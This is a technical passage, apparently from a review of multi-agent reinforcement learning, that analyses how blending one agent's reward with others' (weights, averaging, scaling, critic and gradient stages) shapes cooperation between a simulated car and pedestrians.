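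Peysakhovich and Lerer used only weights of 0 and 1/2 in their experiments. With a weight of up to 1/2, an agent accepts a loss only if its partner gains more than the agent loses, so any sacrifice raises their total reward. With a weight above 1/2, an agent can accept a loss of 5 to give its partner 4. A designer may want a car to make this kind of sacrifice when it yields to a pedestrian.

### The weight at which a car gives way

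In the one-step game the car's weight never made it stop for a waiting pedestrian, because the pedestrian got −1 either way. On a street, going first often does cost the pedestrian something. Someone already on the road may have to jump back, for example. Suppose that going first gains the car 2 and costs the pedestrian 5. The change in the car's blended reward is

2(1 − w) − 5w

which is negative when w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Below that weight the car goes, even though the two parties together lose 3.

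Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule. Their agents blend an individual reward with a reward for a shared task, which takes the place of the other party's reward. Start from the combination of actions that is best for the shared task, and consider one agent that switches to something else. Let g be what it gains in individual reward and L what the shared task loses. Staying is better if

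(1 − w)g < wL, that is, if w > g / (g + L)

With g = 2 and L = 5, this gives 2/7 again. With more agents and actions, there is one such condition for each agent and each alternative action. If some set of weights between 0 and 1 satisfies all these conditions, the best shared outcome is an equilibrium.

The formula also explains why weights had so little effect in the one-step game. When the pedestrian waits, the car gains g = 3 by going and the pedestrian loses L = 0, so w would have to exceed 1 for the car to yield. Durugkar and colleagues add that other equilibria may exist alongside the good one. Such equilibria do exist at a crossing, so a weight above the threshold makes yielding stable but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

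### Twelve pedestrians in one average

When there are several pedestrians, the designer has to combine their rewards before blending them with the car's. A natural way is to average them, as Aryan and colleagues did for their twelve pedestrians.

Averaging changes the threshold a great deal. If going first costs one pedestrian 5 and leaves the other eleven unaffected, the average falls by only 5/12. The car then yields only if

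w > 2 / (2 + 5/12) = 24/29 ≈ 0.83

At w = 1/2 the car goes first. It would give up its gain of 2 only if that one pedestrian lost more than 24.

An equal split between the two groups gives the twelve pedestrians half of the blend together, so each pedestrian gets 1/24 and the car gets 12/24. Counting all thirteen parties equally would take a pedestrian weight of w = 12/13, or about 0.92.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction in different notation. An agent at level 0 ignores others, and an agent at level 1 values its own welfare and that of others equally. But a game with n agents becomes fully cooperative only when every agent is at level n − 1, which is level 12 for thirteen agents.

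Dilution also weakens the protection against injury. In the example game, a second's delay can stand for the loss of 1 that the car suffers when it yields. A selfish car treats a collision as equal to 20 of those losses. With one pedestrian at w = 1/2 the figure is 120, because the collision counts as 60 and the car's own delay as 0.5. With an average over twelve pedestrians the collision counts as

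0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100/12 ≈ 14.2

or about 28 of the car's delays. Most of the extra caution has gone.

If the same blended reward also trains the pedestrians, the dilution affects their behaviour too. A second lost by one pedestrian has a weight of 1/24, while a second lost by the car has a weight of 1/2. If both rewards penalise each second of delay equally, a pedestrian alone at the kerb should wait up to twelve seconds to save the car one. If all twelve pedestrians are waiting for the same car, their combined delay has the same weight as the car's. Averaging is therefore least favourable to a pedestrian whose situation nobody else shares, and most collisions involve only one pedestrian.

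The designer could add up the pedestrians' rewards instead. The threshold for the single pedestrian then returns to 2/7 however many bystanders there are. But at w = 1/2, the total loss of twelve people who each lose half a point now outweighs the car's gain of 2, and the car might hardly move on a busy street. Peysakhovich and Lerer chose averages for a similar reason, since an agent that adds up the rewards of a large group ends up ignoring its own.

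### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

The threshold can also be read from the other end, as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while everyone still cooperates. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, call this the self-interest level. In their scheme each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

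new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average of the others' rewards

so w = 1 − s.

Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating gives the other player 3, and defecting gives the defector 1. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so selfish players both defect and both end up worse off. With sharing, defecting gains a player s × 1 and costs it (1 − s) × 3 through the other's loss. Cooperation is the better choice if

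s < 3(1 − s), that is, if s < 3/4

The self-interest level is therefore 3/4, and w must exceed 1/4. The rule of Durugkar and colleagues gives the same answer, 1/(1 + 3).

The level can never be lower than 1/n. When every agent keeps exactly 1/n of its own reward and shares the rest equally, each receives the average of all the rewards. Whatever raises the total is then also best for each agent, so more sharing is never necessary. The limit is w = 1/2 for two agents and w = 12/13 for thirteen, the weights that count each party equally.

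Group size matters here too. In a version of the dilemma where each player's cooperation spreads a benefit of 3 evenly over all the others, the self-interest level is

3 / (3 + (n − 1))

With thirteen players it falls to 0.2, so w must exceed 0.8. Cooperating still lowers the cooperator's own reward by 1, but each beneficiary's reward now gets only a twelfth of the weight in the shared part.

Willis and colleagues found a way to avoid this in games where agents affect only some of the others. If each player's cooperation helps just one other player, and players share rewards along those links, everyone can keep 3/4 of their own reward however large the group is. At a crossing, the designer would blend in the reward of the pedestrian whom the car is about to delay or endanger and leave out the eleven elsewhere on the map. This is a sensible remedy for dilution, but it requires a rule for deciding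 whom the car affects.

The crossing isn't a social dilemma in their sense, because their definition requires every act of cooperation to raise the total, and the total at the crossing is −2 when both parties hold back. Even their version of Chicken differs from the crossing. It gives each player 3 when both hold back and 0 when both push ahead. When only one pushes ahead, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. The game's self-interest level is 2/3, and sharing works there because the total is highest when both hold back.

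A closer match is a three-player game that Willis and colleagues call Too Many Cooks in Prison, where the total is highest if exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing can turn all three of the best outcomes into equilibria, but it gives every player the same share, so it can't determine which one should defect. Willis and colleagues solve this with unequal shares that select one outcome in advance, but each player then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward. The older price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible total, would not reveal the problem either, because several equally good equilibria can each have a perfect score.

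Willis and colleagues' scheme differs from a blended training reward in a more basic way. Its agents sign a contract and pay one another in a currency they all value equally, so a player who cooperates at a loss gets some of the proceeds. When a designer blends rewards in a simulator, the agents transfer nothing to one another. A pedestrian policy trained to wait for the car receives a higher reward during training, but a person who behaved that way would get none of the time the car saved.

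### Why less sharing sometimes works better

So far the thresholds suggest that a designer can't go far wrong by sharing too much. Experiments with learning agents point the other way.

Durugkar and colleagues tested their blend on a standard chase problem. Four predators hunt one prey on a ten-by-ten wraparound grid and catch it only by surrounding it on all four sides. The shared reward is +1 for a catch and −1 if 100 steps pass without one. Each predator also gets an individual reward for following a preferred style. Three of the styles are known hunting strategies that can catch the prey, and the fourth is random movement.

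Predators worked best as a team when the shared reward was only part of each one's reward. A search with 34 training runs found that the best weights on the shared reward were around 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35. With these weights, the team caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, which the researchers describe as more than twice as good as their strongest baseline. In a second task, where four agents each played one note of a chord, the best weights were much higher, at 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, and the result was more than three times better than with the shared reward alone.

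Part of the explanation must be that most of the predators' individual rewards already encouraged effective hunting. The shared reward arrives only at the end of an episode, while the individual one guides every step. But when the preferences were random, some intermediate mix still beat the purely shared reward, although performance was worse overall, so helpful individual rewards can't be the full explanation.

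Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, which studies agents whose interests conflict. To estimate the self-interest level, they first trained agents selfishly, adding players one at a time, and then raised the shared portion of the reward in steps until the group did about as well as it did at any weight. They repeated each run five times. The test is demanding because the agents start with selfish habits.

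In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents strip a patch bare. The average total was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%. In Clean Up, where seven agents must clean a river before apples will grow, the corresponding share was between 25% and 29%. These shares correspond to w of roughly 0.7 to 0.75. A full team reward would be w = 6/7, or about 0.86.

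When the researchers trained new agents without the gradual schedule, the self-interest level gave better results than the full team reward in both games. They suspect that an agent learns more easily when its own actions visibly affect its reward. With a team reward, most of the signal comes from what others did, and an agent may learn to do little. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) reports a related problem in which groups that shared all rewards failed to divide the work efficiently, while agents that kept some focus on themselves or a smaller team did specialise. Dividing the work tended to get harder as more agents shared rewards.

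Sharing rewards does not always help. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward, and the group did best when one of its five members defected. As at a crossing, the best outcome needed different behaviour from different agents.

For someone designing rewards for pedestrians and cars, these results make w = 12/13 less attractive than it seems from counting everyone equally. A car that receives a thirteenth of its own reward may learn to drive badly. But all of these experiments judged success by a team score, and none had an agent that could be injured. In one of the Clean Up runs, an agent became a full-time cleaner that harvested no apples, and the group benefited. Under an exchange contract the cleaner receives a share of the apples, but a pedestrian in the equivalent role would just stand at the kerb, never crossing.

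### Converting the symbols

Comparing results across these papers requires converting the weights, and it is easy to miss that some formulas count the agent itself twice. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) combines an agent's own payoff with the total for the whole group, which also includes that payoff. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), about automated vehicles at a traffic bottleneck, uses the familiar social value angle, but the sine multiplies a vehicle's marginal cost to society, which includes its own delay, so an angle of 45° gives others a third of the weight instead of half. The conversions below are for two parties.

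| Work | Symbol and what it multiplies | w | Equal weight at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | α, partner's reward | α | 0.5 |
| Durugkar and colleagues | α, shared task reward | α | 0.5 |
| Willis and colleagues | s, own reward | 1 − s | 0.5 |
| Wei and colleagues | α, own reward | 1 − α | 0.5 |
| Schwarting and colleagues | sin φ, other's reward | sin φ / (cos φ + sin φ) | 45° |
| *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* | λ, others' reward, added to full own reward | λ / (1 + λ) | 1 |
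| Xu and colleagues | α, total including own | α / (1 + α) | 1 |
| *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* | sin θ, social cost including own | sin θ / (cos θ + 2 sin θ) | 90° |

An α of 0.5 is thus an equal split for Peysakhovich and Lerer but only w = 1/3 for Xu and colleagues.

### The size of the rewards changes the weight

Even a correctly converted w means little without the size of the rewards it multiplies. Suppose the designer writes the car's reward on a scale k times larger than the pedestrian's, so that the same second of delay costs the car k points and the pedestrian one. The car's real weight on the pedestrian is then

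w / (w + k(1 − w))

At w = 1/2 and k = 2, the car's real weight on the pedestrian is 1/3. The pedestrian trains on the same blend, so its real weight on the car is 2/3. Both nominally share equally but in fact favour the car two to one. At k = 10, they favour it ten to one. Mismatches of this size are easy to create. In Aryan and colleagues' design, for example, the car earns 50 for arriving, while a pedestrian earns 5 for reaching a waypoint.

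Willis and colleagues multiply the first player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by three and leave the second player's alone. This changes the units of one player's score but not the actions or the structure of the game. In the original game, both players cooperate once w is above 1/4. In the scaled version, the first player gains 3 by defecting and reduces the other's payoff by 3, so it needs w above 1/2 to cooperate. The second player gains 1 by defecting and reduces the other's payoff by 9, so it needs w above only 1/10.

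The designer therefore needs a common unit. Seconds of delay would work for the time-related parts of the rewards. Injury is harder, because somebody has to decide how many seconds of a car's delay equal a broken leg. A pedestrian penalty of 100 at w = 1/2 has the same influence on the car as a penalty of 300 at w = 1/4, if the pedestrian's other rewards are also tripled. So readers need the full list of rewards to judge a claim that a study "weighted both sides equally".

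Xu and colleagues avoid the problem of units by proposing to add up the logarithms of the agents' long-run rewards instead of the rewards themselves, an idea from network engineering called proportional fairness. Multiplying one agent's reward by k then only adds a constant, log k, to the objective, so the best choice stays the same. Their main motive is fairness, since the logarithm makes losses count for more when an agent has little left.

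This would suit a pedestrian with a lot to lose, but logarithms need positive numbers and the rewards at a crossing are often negative. For one-step games, Xu and colleagues subtract the lowest payoff that any player can get. In the crossing game that is the pedestrian's −100 for a collision, which becomes 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A designer would have to add a small constant to make the result finite, and the choice of constant would then determine how heavily the collision counts.

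## Choosing where the blend enters the learning algorithm

After choosing a weight, the designer still has to decide what to multiply by it. In an actor-critic method, rewards affect the policy through the critic's predictions, then the advantage, and finally the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy network. The designer can apply the blend at any of these stages.

| Stage | What the designer combines |
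|---|---|
| Reward | The two parties' rewards, at every step |
| Critic | The rewards that the critic learns to predict |
| Advantage | Two advantages, computed with separate critics |
| Gradient | Two directions for adjusting the policy |

In theory, blending the rewards, the advantages or the gradients has the same effect, but in practice the results differ. Blending only what the critic predicts has a different effect even in theory.

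### Why a blended value splits in two

Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, give the example of a car that cares only about everyone's average arrival time. It would sit at a crossroads indefinitely if letting others pass kept lowering the average. They wanted agents that keep some concern for themselves, and they start from the fact that a value is a sum of expected rewards:

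value of the blend = expected sum of γᵗ × [(1 − w) × own reward + w × other's reward]

= (1 − w) × own value + w × other's value

The second line only regroups the terms. An advantage is a difference between values, so it and the gradient split in the same way. Both values must be for the policies that the agents actually follow, so a car's "selfish" critic predicts the car's own return when it follows the policy trained on the blended reward.

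BAROCCO, a method from Ivanov and colleagues, trains a selfish critic and a social critic separately and then blends their advantages. This lets the designer train the social critic with a credit assignment technique, which works out how much of a result each agent's action caused. BAROCCO uses COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which compares the action an agent took with its other possible actions while holding every other agent's action fixed.

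In the crossing game from the first section, suppose the car yields 90% of the time and the pedestrian crosses half the time. The pedestrian's payoff then averages −8.2 for crossing and −1 for waiting, or −4.6 overall. If the pedestrian waits and the car drives on, an ordinary advantage compares the pedestrian's −1 with the overall −4.6 and credits the car with 3.6, although the car did nothing for the pedestrian. COMA compares −1 with what the waiting pedestrian would have received if the car had yielded, which is also −1, so the car gets no credit. If the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, COMA compares the pedestrian's payoff of 2 with the crossing average of −8.2 and credits the car with 2 − (−8.2) = 10.2.

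The undeserved credit averages out over many episodes, but until then it is noise. A single blended critic makes this noise harder to remove, because its one output also contains the car's own progress, comfort and speeding penalties. BAROCCO rescales the advantage only after blending. Rescaling each part to the same spread before blending would change their relative weights, just as changing the units of a reward does.

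For agents that learn action values instead of a separate policy, Ivanov and colleagues use QMIX, which divides the team's value into one contribution per agent. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) proposed QMIX's predecessor, which adds the contributions together. Adding fails at a crossing because the total for a collision, −120, is far below the totals for the other three outcomes. If the agents try all four combinations of actions equally often during learning, the best additive fit makes crossing look 59 points worse than waiting and going look 59 points worse than yielding, so the agents choose the standoff in which the pedestrian waits and the car yields.

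QMIX allows more flexible combinations, but an agent's ranking of its actions still can't depend on what the other agent does at the same moment. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses the same limit in a game where two agents each decide whether to repair a failed component in a system with built-in redundancy. COMA's critic doesn't have this limit because it takes the other agents' actions as input.

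### Efficiency against fairness

Ivanov and colleagues blend an agent's own reward with the total for all agents. Their "fully social" setting therefore uses the weights that count everyone equally, w = 1/2 with two agents and w = 4/5 with five. They first tried a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player has an extra option to sacrifice its own payoff.

| Second player's choice | If the first player defects | If the first player cooperates |
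|---|---|---|
| Defects | 5 each | 0 for the first, 15 for the second |
| Cooperates | 15 for the first, 0 for the second | 10 each |
| Sacrifices itself | 21 for the first, 0 for the second | 21 for the first, 0 for the second |

Cooperating beats defecting once w is above 1/3. The second player prefers to sacrifice itself once 21w > 10, which means w is above about 0.48. At equal weights, it therefore gives up all 10 of its points so that the other player can gain 11. Simple learning agents switched at slightly lower weights, roughly 0.29 and 0.47.

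The same thing happened in a larger game called Eldorado. Two agents gather food and water on a grid, and either can attack the other to steal supplies. An agent receives a reward of 1 for surviving 1,000 steps and −1 for dying earlier. Selfish actor-critic agents kept attacking each other and survived about 800 steps on average. Fully social agents, which weight both agents' rewards equally, survived longer on average, but one agent collected nearly all the resources and accounted for most of the combined lifetime. Lowering the weight to w = 1/3 made the agents more selfish, but it gave the best result for the group, and both agents survived. The action-value version of BAROCCO did not lead to this exploitation at any weight, so the algorithm mattered as well as the weight.

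Agents trained on a plain blended reward did very badly in Eldorado because an agent's episode ends when it dies, so it never receives the penalty for a partner who dies later. The first to die receives one discounted penalty and the survivor receives two, so dying first gives a higher return. BAROCCO avoids this by combining the agents' predicted values instead of their rewards, since the predictions cover a partner's death even if it happens after the agent's own. A simulated car that leaves the scene when it reaches its destination has a similar incentive. It avoids any penalty that its driving causes for pedestrians a few seconds later, unless the designer keeps counting penalties after it leaves.

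Splitting had the opposite effect in the second game, Harvest, which resembles the apple-picking game in the previous section and has five agents. Selfish agents gathered about 200 apples per episode and fully social BAROCCO agents more than 800, but agents trained on the plain blended reward gathered even more. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the added components can hurt performance. Putting more weight on others' rewards raised the total but could make the division less equal. In the action-value version, agents that gave others slightly less than equal weight gathered a few apples fewer but divided them considerably more fairly. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so the credit-assignment argument supports separate critics more strongly than these scores do.

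They also tried replacing the sum with the minimum, so that agents maximise the return of whoever is worst off. This worked well when they took the minimum of long-run values and poorly when they took it at every step. Somebody is always waiting at a crossing, so a step-by-step minimum would penalise ordinary turn-taking. Over a single encounter in the crossing game, even the long-run minimum gives agents no reason to prefer that anyone gets through, because the worse-off party gets −1 in both stable outcomes and in the standoff.

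### Compromises that no weight can select

The minimum can, however, pick out compromises that a weighted sum never will. Call an outcome efficient if no other outcome is at least as good for both parties and better for one. Suppose a car can learn three policies, with these long-run returns:

| Policy | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Always go | 10 | 0 |
| Always yield | 0 | 10 |
| Slow down and negotiate | 4 | 4 |

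All three policies are efficient, but no weight selects negotiating. Its blended value is 4 at every weight, while the better of the other two is always worth at least 5. As w rises from 0 to 1, the best policy switches from "always go" to "always yield" at w = 1/2. If negotiating were worth 6 to each party, weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Ivanov and colleagues mention this limit of linear weights, which applies wherever the curve of efficient outcomes bends inwards.

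The car could instead flip a coin between going and yielding, which gives each party 5 on average, more than negotiating does. This is reasonable when only delays are at stake, but poor when "always go" risks injury, because the person who is hit gets nothing back from the encounters in which the car yielded. If behaviour flips between two extremes as the weight w changes, the designer has reason to suspect that a compromise lies between them, one that no finer adjustment of w will find.

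### A blended critic with an unblended reward

The blend can also enter through the critic alone, when a designer trains one shared critic on the blended reward but computes each agent's advantage from that agent's own reward. This mistake is easy to make because the code already stores each agent's reward separately. Aryan and colleagues trained a shared critic on an equal blend but do not state which reward they used to compute the advantages.

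The effect depends on how the algorithm estimates advantages. The formula in the first section looks one step ahead. Call its result δ. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, add up the δ of later steps as well:

advantage = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, it controls how much the estimate relies on rewards from the simulation and how much on the critic's predictions. Raising λ makes the estimate noisier but passes on less of the critic's error.

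The derivation that follows is the author's own analysis, not a published result. Write r for the agent's own reward and V for the shared critic's prediction of the blended return, and number the steps from the action being judged. Substituting the one-step formula for each δ and collecting terms gives

advantage = Σ (γλ)ᵐ rₘ + (1 − λ) Σ γᵐ λᵐ⁻¹ Vₘ − V₀

where the first sum starts at m = 0 and the second at m = 1. The last term doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't affect which actions training favours. If the critic is accurate, each Vₘ is itself an expected discounted sum of the blended rewards from step m onwards. The blended reward at step m therefore appears in V₁, V₂ and so on up to Vₘ, and its total weight is

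γᵐ (1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λᵐ⁻¹) = γᵐ (1 − λᵐ)

Adding the two parts, a reward m steps after the action counts as

γᵐ × [λᵐ × own reward + (1 − λᵐ) × blended reward]

The discount multiplies both parts equally, so their balance at a given step depends only on λ. With λ = 0.95, the two parts have equal weight when 0.95ᵐ = 1/2, at about 13.5 steps, and the blend outweighs the agent's own rewards after that. A common rule of thumb for how far such an estimate reaches, 1/(1 − γλ), gives about 18 steps with γ = 0.995, where the blend already has 60% of the weight.

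Because the blend contains some of the agent's own reward, the weight on the other party at step m is only w × (1 − λᵐ). The table lists this weight for a nominal w of 1/2 and ten decisions a second. The last column is the car's effective penalty, before discounting, for a collision that gives the car a reward of −20 and the pedestrian −100. A consistent equal blend would give a penalty of 60 in every row.

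| Time from action to collision | Effective w | Car's effective penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same step | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.11 | 29 |
| 1 second | 0.20 | 36 |
| 2 seconds | 0.32 | 46 |
| 5 seconds | 0.46 | 57 |

The car gives the pedestrian's injury almost full weight when the pedestrian is five seconds away, but hardly any when the pedestrian is four metres from the bumper. The pattern is reversed for the pedestrian, with an imminent collision counting at nearly the full 100 and a distant one at closer to 60. In the last second before impact, the pedestrian's policy therefore has a much stronger incentive to avoid the collision than the car's does, even though the designer asked for equal concern.

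Designers normally adjust λ to control noise, but in this set-up it also changes how altruistic the agent is. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions drop out and the agent is entirely selfish, whatever the critic learned. At λ = 0, the immediate reward is the agent's own and everything after it is blended. A simple remedy is to use the same reward for the advantages as for the critic, or to train separate critics and blend their advantages explicitly.

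### Lazy agents

If a consistent blend gives every agent the same reward, an agent can score well without doing anything useful, because its teammates perform well. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 survey of the field, it starts when one agent learns something useful and a second stops exploring because its exploration mostly disrupts the first and lowers the shared reward.

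At a crossing, the pedestrian is more likely than the car to learn to stand still. Early in training, stepping out ends in collisions, while standing still lets the car arrive and earns the pedestrian half of the car's reward. A pedestrian that never crosses can look cooperative in the statistics because collisions fall and the blended return rises.

*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, by McKee, Gemp and colleagues, describes a stranger version, in which most agents work for others and a few specialise in being served. As the first section explained, each agent has a target angle for how rewards should be divided and loses reward for missing it. The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, five per episode, on an apple-harvesting game and on Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from the previous section. In uniform populations, all agents had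 the same target (0°, 45° or 90°). In varied ones, the targets spread by roughly 6 to 11 degrees around an average between 15° and 75°.

| Population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

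The equality score runs from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all agents receive the same. In the harvesting game, the uniform altruists earned the highest total reward but had by far the lowest equality. Each agent's objective favored rewards going to others, but some agents had to collect them, and only a few did. Two fully altruistic parties at a crossing have the same problem.

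McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps, and the median agent earned more in varied populations (27.8 against 15.8 in the harvesting game and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But that comparison pools populations with different average targets, and the researchers trained no uniform population at 75°, where the varied ones did best. The varied and uniform populations have the same average target only at 45°, where total rewards differed by less than the spread between runs and were no more equal with variety. A high but not extreme target might account for much of the benefit.

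In the varied populations examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, so differences in preferences helped determine who did the unrewarded work. At a crossing, giving the pedestrians more concern for others than the car has would make the pedestrians wait.

### Adjusting the gradient

Blending at the last stage, the gradient, allows operations that a weighted sum of rewards can't reproduce. The algorithm can compare the direction that would help the agent with the direction that would help the group, and apply a different rule when the two conflict.

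Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, propose altruistic gradient adjustment, or AgA. It follows the group's gradient with an added correction:

update = group gradient + k × (own gradient + curvature term)

The curvature term measures how quickly the group's gradient changes nearby. The algorithm chooses the sign of k so that the correction pulls learning towards stable solutions for the group and away from unstable ones. In a two-player example, following the group's gradient alone reached the highest total reward but made the first player's reward rise and fall during learning, while AgA kept that player's reward near its peak.

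In a public goods game where the best possible total was 3, AgA averaged 2.90, compared with 2.81 for the group's gradient alone and 2.32 for selfish learning. In Cleanup, it beat the next best method by about 56%. In a StarCraft battle with ten units that each had their own reward, AgA won 93% of games. Each step took two to three times as long as with ordinary methods, but AgA needed far fewer steps in the public goods game.

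These results are mostly about groups, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on the collective objective. The formula can also harm individual agents, because when k is negative, the update subtracts the agent's own gradient. A pedestrian's policy could then move directly against the pedestrian's interests because this helps stabilize the group's learning.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, protect the individual more directly. Their method, FCGrad, trains two value networks for each agent, one for its own return and one for the group's average, and computes a gradient from each. If the gradients are broadly compatible, FCGrad uses a weighted sum. If they conflict, it takes the gradient of whichever return is lower and removes the part that would harm the other return.

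Suppose a pedestrian policy has two adjustable parameters. The pedestrian's own return improves in the direction (1, 0) and the group's in the direction (−1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives −1, and a negative result means conflict. Averaging the two directions gives (0, 0.5), which helps the group and does nothing for the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is worse off than the group, FCGrad instead uses

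(1, 0) + ½ × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

This helps the pedestrian and, for a small step, leaves the group's return unchanged.

Kim and Sycara prove that small enough updates lower neither return. They also prove that an agent's return converges to the group's average if conflicts keep recurring, though they admit this condition may not hold in practice. They ran tests in a coin-collecting game where 15 of every 16 coins belonged to one agent, and in versions of Cleanup and Harvest where some agents started in better positions. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns, where 0 is perfect equality.

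| Method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

FCGrad was the fairest of these five in every game, and in Cleanup its average return roughly matched that of agents trained purely for the group. But a plain weighted sum with the same two value networks was enough to remove most of the inequality in the coin game and Cleanup. AgA clearly outperformed the other methods in the version of Cleanup that Li and colleagues used but did poorly in this one, so neither ranking is settled.

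The guarantee does not fully protect the pedestrian, because each agent's update protects only that agent's own return and the group average. An update to the car's policy can therefore lower the pedestrian's return if the car gains more than the pedestrian loses. The pedestrian's own updates can respond only by changing how the pedestrian behaves, for instance by making it wait more. A designer could prevent this by adding a third gradient to the car's update, for the pedestrian's return alone, and forbidding steps that lower that return. Equal returns are also a questionable goal when the two rewards have different units.

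### Letting agents learn their own preferences

Two methods from 2026 have the agents learn their priorities instead of using weights set by the designer. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) motivates its method with two automated cars at an intersection without signals. The cars may collide if both strongly prefer speed, and they both wait if both strongly prefer safety. They do better if one emphasises safety and yields while the other emphasises getting through.

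These preferences are over objectives such as speed and safety, not over people, so they have no direct equivalent in w. Each agent has a small planner network that chooses the agent's current priorities from its observations. The agent's advantage is the team's advantage plus a smaller term that weights its own objectives by those priorities. The planner learns from the team's advantage without this smaller term, plus a bonus when agents choose different priorities.

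In a task where two agents must cover two landmarks, the agents came to prefer different landmarks and succeeded every time, while MAPPO with the same fixed priorities for every agent succeeded 80% of the time. In a drone task called Catch, success rose from 53% to 94%. Gains elsewhere were mostly small, and each figure averages only three runs. Too large a bonus for variety slowed learning, and too much weight on individual objectives made it unstable.

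Equal weights didn't determine who should yield at the crossing. The planner addresses this by assigning the roles, but it does so based on what helps the team. If the team's reward rises fastest when pedestrians take the cautious role, the planner will always assign it to them.

*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) gives each agent COMA-style credit separately for every objective and blends the objectives at the advantage. It also adjusts each agent's priorities according to their effect on the team's result. An agent updates its policy using its current priorities, the team collects new experience, and the algorithm then works out how different priorities would have changed the result. The designer still fixes the priorities of the team as a whole.

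They tested this on four small coordination tasks, scoring each method by how good a range of trade-offs it found between task success and energy use. Counterfactual credit alone scored 4% to 15% higher than the stronger of their PPO baselines with a central critic. Adding learned priorities raised the score by only another 0.4% to 1.6%, about as much as scores varied between runs. These results suggest that working out each agent's contribution helps more than learning what each agent should prioritize. However, all the agents shared one team reward, so none had a separate interest that the team could sacrifice.

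## A half-and-half blend tested: twelve pedestrians and one car

Aryan and colleagues found that a car trained alongside twelve pedestrians reached its destination more often and had fewer collisions than a car trained without pedestrians that learned. It is hard to tell how much the equal blend contributed, because the pedestrians also earned a bonus for waiting and the researchers tried no other weight.

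### The map and the go-or-wait choice

The simulated town is 120 metres square, with a four-way intersection, a T-junction and six crosswalks. The car has up to 50 seconds to reach a goal while the pedestrians walk around and cross the roads. Aryan and colleagues wanted the car to deal with several pedestrians at once, and they note that a recent similar study had no more than three.

The pedestrians decide very little for themselves. A script finds each one's shortest route through a network of 40 points and moves it along at 1 to 2 metres per second. The learned policy, which all twelve share, chooses only between "go" and "wait". When a pedestrian chooses to go, a random draw determines whether it uses a crosswalk or jaywalks:

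chance of jaywalking = 0.25 × jaywalking tendency

At the start of each episode, the simulator gives each pedestrian a tendency to jaywalk between 0 and 1. The most reckless pedestrians jaywalk a quarter of the time, and the average is 12.5%. The critic receives everyone's tendency during training, but the car never does, so it can't tell a cautious pedestrian from a reckless one until somebody steps into the road.

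Aryan and colleagues sorted the pedestrians into four groups by tendency and measured jaywalking rates of 3.2%, 9.4%, 15.7% and 21.6%. The formula alone predicts 3.1%, 9.4%, 15.6% and 21.9%. The match confirms that the simulator works as designed, but it isn't evidence about learned behaviour, because a pedestrian cannot choose the crosswalk and can protect itself only by waiting. The pedestrians that Pu and colleagues trained have more options because their policy controls acceleration.

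The car controls its own acceleration and steering, with a top speed of 30 km/h. If it leaves the road, the simulator puts it back at the edge and cuts its speed to 30%. An episode ends when the car comes within three metres of its goal, when time runs out, or when the car's centre comes within 1.5 metres of a pedestrian's centre, which counts as a collision.

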